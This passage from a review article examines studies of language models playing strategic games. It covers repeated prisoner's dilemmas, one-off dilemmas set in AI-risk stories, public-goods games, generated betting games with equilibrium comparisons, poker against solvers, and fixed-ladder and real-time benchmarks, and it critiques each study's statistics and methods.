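The two models' average scores in this tournament were nevertheless close, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. The comparison is probably misleading, because GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when many players still cooperated. Gemini also played in the later phases, when nearly everyone defected and earned 1 point per move.

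When the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 per cent, Gemini's readiness to defect did not help it. It stayed at two places, while GPT-4o mini grew to three and a program that used Bayesian inference to identify its opponent's strategy grew to seven. Against grim trigger, Gemini cooperated in 70 per cent of its moves and earned 21.9 points per match. Cooperating on every move would have earned about 29 points in a match of average length, although chance differences in match length may explain some of the gap.

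Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written reasoning drove their choices. When the chance of ending was 25 per cent, for example, Gemini cooperated in 62.5 per cent of the sampled moves where it mentioned how long the game might last, and in 81.6 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation. Gemini's play also changed greatly when the experimenters changed the chance of ending, which is better evidence that it took the future into account. However, they ran each condition only once, with cheap models that are now outdated. They also called the moves C and D and used the textbook payoffs, so remembering the game from training may have helped the models.

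People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again, but some small models don't. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares five small open models with an earlier experiment on people. In that experiment, people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner for 100 rounds, and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent).

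Qwen earned 300 points with a fixed partner, compared with an average of 212 for people. It could earn this much only because its partner also cooperated every time. Always cooperating would earn nothing against a player who always defects.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* uses a larger range of opponents, 240 classic programs, and reports that language models did as well as tit-for-tat or better. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't name the models and some of its results conflict. It says in one place that the models adapted faster than people when the opponent changed strategy, and in another that they adapted worse. Its table lists a score of 4.25 points for the models against fixed opponents, with a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent. If 4.25 is a score per round, it is impossible, because a player cooperating at that rate would average only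 3.37 even if the opponent always cooperated.

### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso gives the widest comparison of models. Overall cooperation rates, averaged over ten games, range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include games about paying for a public good or sharing a limited resource. The table covers six of the models, and its middle columns show how often each model cooperated just after its opponent had cooperated or defected.

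| | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
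| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a ten-round game. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated about half the time in round 9 but almost never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, so most of the 43 per cent of cases in which it defected at the end were probably games where the opponent was already defecting.

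Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, whereas Gemini builds trust in order to exploit it. The data fit this account, but Affonso acknowledges a simpler explanation, that the Claude models aren't inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The pattern also doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9.

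Against tit-for-tat, Gemini's pattern earns the maximum of 32 points and Claude's earns 30. The 2-point gap isn't necessarily a failure, because the paper's sample prompt gives the rules and payoffs but no goal. Affonso also contrasts Claude's 57 per cent with the 10 to 20 per cent of people who cooperate in a final round. But those people were playing other people, while Claude was playing fixed programs, some of which never defected first.

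### What counts as holding a grudge?

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they respond to the opponent's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator", a model that usually returns cooperation and seldom cooperates after a defection. The Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders", which also usually return cooperation but cooperate after less than 3 per cent of defections. GPT-5 Nano is an "unconditional defector". Llama 3.3 70B has its own category because it cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent).

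The label "grudge-holder" isn't justified, because it is based only on how often a player cooperates right after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score zero on this measure, but tit-for-tat resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, while grim trigger never cooperates again. Distinguishing them requires looking further back than one round, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4, to see how a player responds to an opponent who once defected but has gone back to cooperating.

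Affonso also applies the threshold inconsistently. Affonso calls GPT-4.1 a strict reciprocator, although it cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders can be distinguished much more reliably from unconditional defectors, since every model in those two groups returned cooperation at least 50 percentage points more often than any unconditional defector.

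### How far can the rates be compared?

Nine of the 25 models, including all the strongest ones, played only against fixed programs, and played each combination of game and opponent once. Their overall rates are based on 56 to 90 games each, so the margin of error is about 6 to 10 percentage points either way. The other 16 models, mostly small and cheap, also played against each other, with five games planned for each pairing.

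This difference in opponents distorts comparisons between the two groups. Affonso reports that Anthropic's four leading models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggests that cooperation may grow with capability. But both Opus 4.6 and Haiku mostly copied their opponent's previous move, and that move was cooperative 72 per cent of the time for Opus and only 50 per cent for Haiku.

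In Affonso's figures, Haiku cooperated about 37 per cent of the time after the first round. If it had kept the same habits but faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 32 points to 17. This is a rough estimate, because opponents also respond to the model, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the experiment's design.

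The trends within companies are also weaker than they look. Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but this compares a Mini model with one from the smaller Nano line. Across the three Mini models, cooperation still fell sharply, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent. Cooperation did not decline steadily among the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent.

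Defection rises from about 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso overstates the increase by warning that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

Google's Flash models moved the other way, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. The Pro models fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1, and the intervals around those two figures don't overlap. A buyer therefore can't predict whether a new release will cooperate more or less than the old one.

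The number of games is also uncertain. Affonso's description of the methods gives 54,560 games for the first group and about 3,300 for the second, or nearly 57,900 in all, but the stated total is 51,906. The small models were supposed to face the same opponents equally often, but their cooperation rates are based on anywhere from 262 to 616 games, so their averages may cover different mixes of opponents.

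A higher cooperation rate doesn't always mean that the players scored more in total. In one version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns defecting then average 3.5 points each per round, while two who always cooperate get 3. The highest combined score in that game therefore comes from cooperating 50 per cent of the time.

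Even so, the large differences between models remain. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, even with opponents who had just cooperated, whereas Anthropic's four leading models reciprocated cooperation about 90 per cent of the time. The exact ranking and the trends across generations are much less certain.

### Dilemmas in realistic stories

Models rank very differently when they face a dilemma once, in a realistic story. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The story makes clear which outcomes are better and worse without giving numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

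The table below covers the seven models that appear in both experiments. The first column shows each model's overall cooperation rate in Affonso's experiment. The second shows how often two copies of the model both cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma stories.

| | Repeated games with stated payoffs | One-off dilemmas in stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 70% | 98% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 69% | 75% |
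| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 57% | 18% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56% | 9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 20% | 84% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 6% | 66% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 49% |

The Gemini results are less contradictory than they seem, because a game played once is like the last round of a repeated game, and Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. The Claude models' high cooperation rates in the stories also fit their willingness to cooperate at the end of a repeated game.

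The results for the two small OpenAI models are harder to reconcile, but the way the payoffs were presented probably explains some of the difference. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to the stories, the GPT-5 models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 15 to 30 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When they showed only the payoffs, without the stories, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average.

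When the game is told as a story, a model may limit autonomous weapons because it considers them dangerous, whatever the other side does. High cooperation in these scenarios could therefore come from safety training rather than a general willingness to cooperate. A model's cooperation rate in a payoff matrix with no story may be a poor predictor of what it would advise a minister, and vice versa.

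Cobben and colleagues then tried to increase cooperation by adding arrangements such as messages, contracts or a trusted mediator to the prompt. Across six models and all the games, a mediator who privately recommends a move to each side helped most, raising the share of choices that gave the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points.

Other arrangements sometimes backfired. In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. A promise to cooperate can evidently invite exploitation when defecting is the best reply to it.

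### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

The public-goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens and can put any number into a shared fund. Each player then receives half a token for every token in the fund, so a contributed token returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 10 if nobody contributes, but a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends with 25.

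Two papers from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less in such games. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, these reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary ones and were less willing to punish free-riders. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it less cooperative. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning*, players chose each round whether to join a group whose members could punish and reward one another. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models struggled to sustain cooperation, while some ordinary models kept it high.

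Part of this result may come from comparing models that differ in more than reasoning. The effect doesn't appear in some closer comparisons in Affonso's data. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with its thinking mode on and 39.8 per cent with it off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with thinking on and 28.5 per cent with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.0 per cent for its ordinary model, V3.

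These comparisons are not decisive either. The ordinary models in Affonso's experiment could write out their reasoning in the answer before choosing, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less. The rates also combine public-goods games with other games. According to Affonso's description of the public-goods payoffs, the software multiplies total contributions by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 and then shares the result equally. Taken literally, this means the group would get back less than it put in, and contributing nothing would be best for everyone. The description may just be loosely worded, but it makes these games weak evidence about free-riding.

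The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Cobben and colleagues classified the reasoning of four models in their scenarios. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common where the outcome was bad for the group, and reasoning about total welfare was 21 points more common where it was good. More reasoning could therefore make a model either more or less cooperative. The reasoning may not have caused the choice, though, since a model may write reasons that fit a choice it was already likely to make.

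### Does less cooperation mean more skill?

Defecting is the best response in a single prisoner's dilemma, but over ten rounds the best plan depends on the opponent, so low cooperation is not necessarily a sign of strategic ability. The table shows the points that four simple plans earn against three programs, using the standard payoffs. The third plan defects in round 1 to test whether the opponent retaliates, cooperates in round 2, and then plays the best reply based on how the opponent responded.

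| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Defect only in round 10** | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Test the opponent in round 1** | 48 | 31 | 13 | 30.7 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 14 | 14 | 26 |

For simplicity, the third row assumes that the player can tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger after the test. An early defection gains a lot against a player who never retaliates, loses almost nothing against tit-for-tat, and loses a lot against grim trigger. A skilled player therefore has to consider how likely each opponent is. Always defecting earns more than defecting only in the last round if more than half of the opponents never retaliate.

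GPT-5 Nano's play was close to the bottom row. It would do well among players who tolerate defection and badly among those who punish it. Affonso's leading Claude models always cooperated with the program that always cooperates, so they earned about 30 of the 50 points available in the standard version of the game. They gave up about 20 points, far more than the 2 they would give up against tit-for-tat. Without an explicit goal, it is unclear whether this shows weak strategy or a preference for fairness. Affonso could get closer to an answer with the existing data by reporting each model's points against each program as a share of the maximum.

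The clearest sign of skill in these experiments is how Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play in the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros. It had an explicit goal, cooperated when that usually benefited it, and defected when it didn't. This change wouldn't be visible in its overall cooperation rate across the tournaments. GPT-4o mini cooperated at a high rate, which looked sensible in long games but was a serious error in short ones.

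Some of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios offer another check because they are stag hunts, where cooperating is the best reply to cooperation and the only reason to refuse is doubt about the other player. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but 85 per cent of stag hunts, as a self-interested player who trusted its partner would. Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in only 2 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 20 per cent of stag hunts. Copies of Grok playing each other were often too cautious to reach the outcome that was best for each of them.

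Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and the two players' joint earnings. Joint earnings are an incomplete measure of good behavior, because two sellers who cooperate to keep prices high gain at their customers' expense.

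## How well do models play with hidden cards, and how far can they be exploited?

Two-player zero-sum games are a cleaner test of strategic competence than the prisoner's dilemma. Generosity only helps the opponent, so a model that is told to win and keeps losing is playing badly. Betting games with hidden cards, such as poker, are especially useful because good play requires bluffing.

### Why correct play includes bluffing

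Suppose Alice and Bob each put 1 chip into a pot. Alice gets a King or a Jack with equal probability, and Bob always gets a Queen, which both of them know. Alice may then bet 2 chips. If she does, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call, which means matching her 2 chips and comparing cards. If she doesn't bet, they compare cards straight away. The higher card wins the pot.

Alice should always bet with the King. A bet with the Jack is a bluff, because it wins only if Bob folds. The table shows her average winnings in chips per deal.

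| | Bob always folds to a bet | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice never bluffs** | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice bluffs half the time** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Alice always bluffs** | 1 | 0 |

If Alice bluffs with probability *b*, she averages *b* chips if Bob always folds and 1 − *b* if he always calls. She can guarantee herself at most 0.5 chips, by bluffing half the time. Never bluffing and always bluffing both guarantee her nothing, so each has an exploitability of 0.5. In general, with a pot of *P* and a bet of *B*, her equilibrium probability of bluffing is *B*/(*P* + *B*).

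Bob's equilibrium strategy is to call half the time. If he does, Alice averages 0.5 chips however often she bluffs, so only an opponent who knows or guesses her bluffing habit can exploit it, as in matching pennies.

### How GENSTRAT generates new games

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker, so Shadarevian and colleagues generate new betting games for GENSTRAT. The software uses a number called a seed to draw a random sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and peeks at hidden cards, along with the deck, hand sizes and scoring rules. It joins the rule texts for the individual components into a rulebook.

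The software then simulates random play and rejects games that work badly, such as those in which players make more than ten moves each on average or one seat wins more than 65 per cent of the decided deals. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed all the checks. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these games for their benchmark, each time adding the one that differed most from those already chosen.

They describe each game on five axes, which they measure by simulating simple players instead of language models.

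| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **State space** | How many different situations players meet in 3,000 random deals |
| **Temporal contingency** | How much the comparison between moves depends on later play and unseen cards |
| **Opponent dependence** | How much the comparison between moves changes from one opponent to another |
| **Information** | How much a simulated player loses by planning as if it hadn't seen its own cards |
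| **Precision** | How much a player loses by choosing a move close to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet |

A high temporal contingency score doesn't always mean that a game requires planning. The paper points out that a one-move game of guessing a hidden coin would get the highest possible score.

The game with seed 4643 is among the eight hardest. Its deck has eight cards, the 10, Jack, Queen and King of two suits. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and gets three cards. Some hands let a player secretly see one of the opponent's cards. There are up to two rounds of betting, possibly followed by other events such as a card swap. The player with the higher total then wins the pot. A King counts 13 but carries a 3-point penalty, so it is worth no more than a 10, and a model that relies on poker habits will overrate it.

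The rules also contain a trap, which is a worthless option to peek at an opponent's card. Players may take it before the second round of betting, with a 50 per cent chance of paying 1 chip. Each player then draws one of the two cards left in the deck. The players now hold all eight cards, four each, so each can work out the other's hand before making another decision, even without having peeked.

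### The tournament

A model receives the rulebook and, on each turn, a list of legal moves and everything it has seen so far. It is told to win as many chips as possible on average. A match lasts one deal. The model has no memory of earlier deals and isn't told who its opponent is. Each pair of models plays every deal from both seats.

The difference between two models' ratings predicts the margin between their results. If one wins 3 chips and the other loses 3, the margin is 6. Llama 3.3 70B is rated 3.28 below GPT-6 Astra, so it would lose about 1.6 chips per deal to Astra on average. The ratings below are based on 20,206 pairs of deals.

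| | Rating (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| **GPT-5.4** | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
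| **DeepSeek V3.1** | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| **Qwen 3.5** | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The broad ranking is reliable, but the order of the top models is uncertain. The three models added in September, Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each played only three to five opponents. Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from 100 pairs of deals against Fable 5.1, where Astra won by an average of 0.84 chips. When Astra played GPT-5.4 directly, its average margin was 0.02 chips over 260 pairs. Llama, the weakest model, trails Qwen by more than Qwen trails Astra, so Llama alone accounts for most of the range.

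The gap between the top and bottom models is larger in games with high temporal contingency. It is 1.8 chips in the third of games that score lowest on this axis and 5.0 chips in the third that score highest. Larger stakes explain some of this difference. Shadarevian and colleagues picked the eight hardest games with a formula that combines all five axes. In those games, the gap is 1.7 times its overall size in chips, but 1.35 times after adjusting for stakes.

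Much of the gap between weak and strong models comes from poor basic card play. More than half of the three weakest models' deficit comes from deals in which they held weak hands, and the error that lost them the most was calling a bet with a weak hand. Llama may also have struggled to read the rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Its disadvantage in games with many possible situations shrinks by more than half when the analysis controls for rulebook length.

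Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 also left out or misstated a detail, such as whether an auction winner swaps a random card or a chosen one. But both players read the same text, and when Shadarevian and colleagues excluded the affected games, only models of similar strength changed places in the ranking.

### Play against a perfect opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games to see how close the models come to perfect play. Ten models then played both seats against these strategies, and the best average result possible was to break even. The five frontier models broke even, at −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

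The paper concludes that almost every move by the frontier models was a best response. The match results alone are weak support for this, because the interval for the frontier models runs from −0.24 to +0.28. The regret of 66,306 decisions in 24 of the solved games is better evidence. Regret is measured in chips and calculated as if both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. The table shows the percentage of decisions with zero regret.

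| | Easiest third of games | Hardest third of games |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | 98 | 93 |
| **Weakest models** | 89 | 69 |

Astra chose a zero-regret move 99.1 per cent of the time, and at least 98.6 per cent at every level of difficulty. This is very strong play, but many of these decisions must have been easy, since even the weakest models got 89 per cent right in the easiest games.

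The main limitation is that most of the hardest games are too large to solve. Shadarevian and colleagues could score decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, so it isn't known how far the best model is from perfect play in the games where models differ most.

### Why failing to randomise costs so little

A player can have zero regret without ever randomising. If Bob plays his equilibrium strategy, Alice does equally well by bluffing or not bluffing with the Jack, so neither choice causes regret. To test randomising separately, Shadarevian and colleagues found situations where the equilibrium strategy randomises and gave each model the same prompt ten times. Astra gave more than one answer in only 9 per cent of these situations. The strongest models nearly always chose the move with the higher probability in the equilibrium strategy.

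GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium mix of moves. On average, matching it would require shifting 7 per cent of the model's probability from one move to another, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The figure was 19 per cent for Astra and 39 per cent for Llama. We can learn little from the equivalent figures for Google's models, because the experiment used a fixed random seed for them, which made their ten answers repeat.

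An opponent who knew these habits and exploited them perfectly would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 against the strongest group on average, and 0.13 against the weakest. One reason the gains are small is that always making the same choice may be close to the equilibrium strategy. If a move is used 80 per cent of the time at equilibrium, a player who always makes it is only 20 percentage points off.

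These situations may also be rare. Always bluffing costs Alice 0.5 chips per deal against the best response, but if only one deal in eight involved such a choice, her average loss would be about 0.06 chips per deal.

Random cards can also make a fixed rule unpredictable. Suppose Alice's low card is equally likely to be the Jack of hearts or the Jack of clubs. If she always bluffs with hearts and never with clubs, she bluffs half the time without randomising, and Bob can't exploit it. This can't fully explain the small losses, because Shadarevian and colleagues also found situations where every optimal strategy randomises.

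The calculation assumes that the model plays perfectly everywhere else, so it leaves out the model's other mistakes. The weakest models lose 0.88 chips per deal even to an equilibrium opponent that does not try to exploit them, so their total exploitability must be far higher than 0.13.

In matching pennies, by contrast, randomising is the only skill, so the same failure made the models Foster tested badly exploitable. GENSTRAT matches also last only one deal, so an opponent has no time to learn habits such as the overly regular switching Foster observed.

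### Can models read an opponent?

Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't earn the most against a weak opponent. In the example with Alice and Bob, never bluffing earns 1 chip per deal against someone who always calls, twice what equilibrium play earns.

Something similar happened in a small GENSTRAT game with a Jack, a Queen and a King, in which the rules reveal who holds the Queen. In equilibrium, a player with the Jack bluffs with probability 9/13. GPT-5.4 and Astra worked this out in their written reasoning, but almost every bet in the tournament came from a player with the King. GPT-5.4 folded the Queen, which was right against players who never bluff. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama, which always called. Astra's rating in this game was −0.95, although it met very few opponents.

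Shadarevian and colleagues tested this more directly by having models play against the strategy programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4. Including the program's strategy in the rulebook raised a model's margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game, compared with playing the same deals without it.

The table gives each model's score in the five games with a known best response, where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best.

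| | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.98 | not tested |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 0.97 | not tested |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Gemma was only average in the tournament, but it replied almost perfectly once it knew its opponent's strategy. At least in games small enough to solve, the main difficulty for most of these models is now predicting what the opponent will do, rather than working out the best reply.

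However, the models had only one deal to work out their opponent's strategy, so their lower scores when it was hidden aren't evidence that they learn badly. The paper says it did not test whether a model could work out its opponent's strategy over repeated play.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with these results. A language model scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. In games where a player's own cards mattered most, models that reasoned more about their cards tended to win more. In games with high temporal contingency, models that planned more tended to win more. Reasoning more about the opponent was not associated with winning more. Models may reason about opponents badly, or a single deal may give them too little information.

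### Poker

Results in real poker are worse, but they come from older models. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in two-player games of Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker with six cards, and limit Texas hold'em, which uses a full deck and fixed bet sizes.

The strongest opponents were CFR+ in Leduc and Deep CFR in Texas hold'em. Both use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays the game many times and shifts towards moves that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games, the program's average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Deep CFR approximates the calculation with a neural network because the full game is too large to calculate exactly. The table shows how many chips five of the models lost over 100 games.

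| | Lost to CFR+ in Leduc | Lost to Deep CFR in Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 8 | 167 |
| **o4-mini** | 8 | 117 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 24 | 205 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 25 | 57.5 |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 114 | 323.5 |

All eight models lost in both games, which is unlikely to be bad luck. The individual figures are much less reliable. A player can win or lose up to 14 chips in a single Leduc game, so a loss of 8 chips over 100 games is practically a draw. In Texas hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from one older learning program and lost 105 to another, but luck may explain these results as much as skill does.

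Dai and colleagues looked for the causes of the models' errors in their written reasoning. Some errors were factual. GPT-4o called a King and a 10 of different suits a weak hand and favoured folding, although the hand has about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Models also relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating, and sometimes acted against their own conclusions. Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly that a 3 and a 10 were weak and that it should fold, but then raised.

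GPT-4.1 mini scored samples of this reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.56 for getting the facts right and 1.85 for acting in line with its reasoning, so misjudging the cards seems to have been the bigger problem. These scores may be unreliable because there were only 20 samples per model and GPT-4.1 mini was also one of the players it judged.

Comparing the poker results with those from GENSTRAT mixes old models with new ones and large games with small ones, so the two may seem to disagree about how good models are. In Leduc, the better models of 2025 already came close to breaking even against CFR+. The heavy losses came in Texas hold'em, and Dai and colleagues tested none of the models that now lead the GENSTRAT ranking.

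### A fixed ladder of opponents

A model's tournament rating depends on which players are in the tournament. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing models against a ladder of programs from Botzone, an online platform where people enter game-playing programs. The lowest level picks legal moves at random, and each higher level typically beats the one below it 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the programs stay the same, a model tested next year can be compared directly with one tested today.

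The benchmark covers five board games with no hidden information, including chess, and three games with hidden cards or tiles: two-player Texas hold'em, the Chinese card game Fight the Landlord and mahjong. In these three games, a model plays 64 matches against each program, with an equal number in each seat. Every model gets the same random deals. A match of Texas hold'em lasts 20 hands.

Li and colleagues report that the best of five leading models, notably Gemini, reached the middle to upper levels of the ladder in several games. Larger Qwen3 models also did better than smaller ones.

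The levels aren't comparable across games because they depend on which programs people happened to enter. The middle of the mahjong ladder may be much weaker or stronger than the middle of the chess ladder. Li and colleagues also built a Go version but left it out because the models' reasoning often broke down late in the game, or the models ran out of time or made invalid moves.

### When the clock is running

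BotzoneBench allows a model five minutes per move, which suits models that reason at length. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tested models under time pressure. They built a wargame called STAR in which two models command identical armies on a hexagonal grid, and enemy units are hidden unless they are within view. In one version the models take turns and have unlimited time, while in the other the game continues as they think. The table shows how often some of the models won.

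| | Unlimited time | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 100% | 21% |
| **Kimi K2 Instruct** | 14% | 34% |
| **Qwen3-30B Thinking** | 50% | 42% |
| **Qwen3-30B Instruct** | 23% | 73% |
| **GLM-4.6** | 71% | 75% |

The "Thinking" versions reason at length before they act, and the "Instruct" versions answer quickly. Each Thinking version had a higher win rate than its Instruct counterpart when time was unlimited, but a lower one in real time. This may be because the Thinking versions make fewer moves. Qwen3-30B Instruct made 492 moves per game and its Thinking version only 95. About 31 per cent of the Instruct version's moves were invalid, compared with 19 per cent of the Thinking version's, but it still made far more valid moves.

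The percentages are rough. Fourteen models played the version with unlimited time and 18 played in real time, so the opponents differed between the two versions. Several win rates with unlimited time are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that some models played each of the other 13 only once.

A model's speed also depends on the computers that run it. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success in real-time play partly to fast hosting. The clock and the hosting are part of the harness, so a loss in real-time play doesn't show that the model planned badly.

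### Where specialised programs still win

Specialised programs still play better than language models in large, well-studied games. Deep CFR beat every language model that Dai and colleagues tested at limit Texas hold'em, and Libratus, described in 2018, beat top professionals at the harder no-limit version. In small generated games, the best language models now play about as well as an exact solution, except that they fail to randomise. Large generated games have no specialised program for comparison because they are too big to solve exactly on one machine.

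A language model can also play with the help of other software. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, to consult a poker solver before each move. Over 100 games, it lost 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc and 5 to Deep CFR in Texas hold'em, compared with 68.5 and 101 without the training and the solver. The researchers attribute the remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver. Nearly all the strategic skill comes from the solver, so the result is weak evidence of the model's own competence, but an opponent would be playing against both.

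## How much do models gain when they bargain?

Unlike two poker players, a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, although they want different prices. A test of bargaining therefore has to measure whether they reach a deal, how much they gain in total, and how they divide that gain.

### How to score a deal

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. A sale then creates a surplus of 40, and any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal. At a price of 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15, so the buyer's share of the surplus is 62.5 per cent.

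Delay can reduce these gains. Economists model this with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each extra round. With a discount factor of 0.95, a deal originally worth 40 is worth 40 × 0.95⁴, or about 32.6, if it comes four rounds late.

The agreement rate is the percentage of negotiations that end in a deal. Joint efficiency is the surplus that the two sides obtain together, as a percentage of the most they could have obtained. Neither measures how well each side did, since a price of 61 and a price of 99 both produce the full surplus of 40. When a contract covers other terms besides price, such as quantity or start date, the two sides can agree every time and still miss much of the possible surplus.

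A high agreement rate can be a sign of weak bargaining. A buyer who reaches a deal in 80 per cent of negotiations, gaining 25 from each deal and nothing from the rest, averages 20 per negotiation, which is more than a buyer who always reaches a deal but gains only 15 each time.

### An opponent with a secret limit

Early studies mostly had language models negotiate with each other, as in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024). With such tests, readers can't easily tell whether a model bargained well or its opponent bargained badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the second model with a program. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a model has up to ten rounds to agree on a price with the program.

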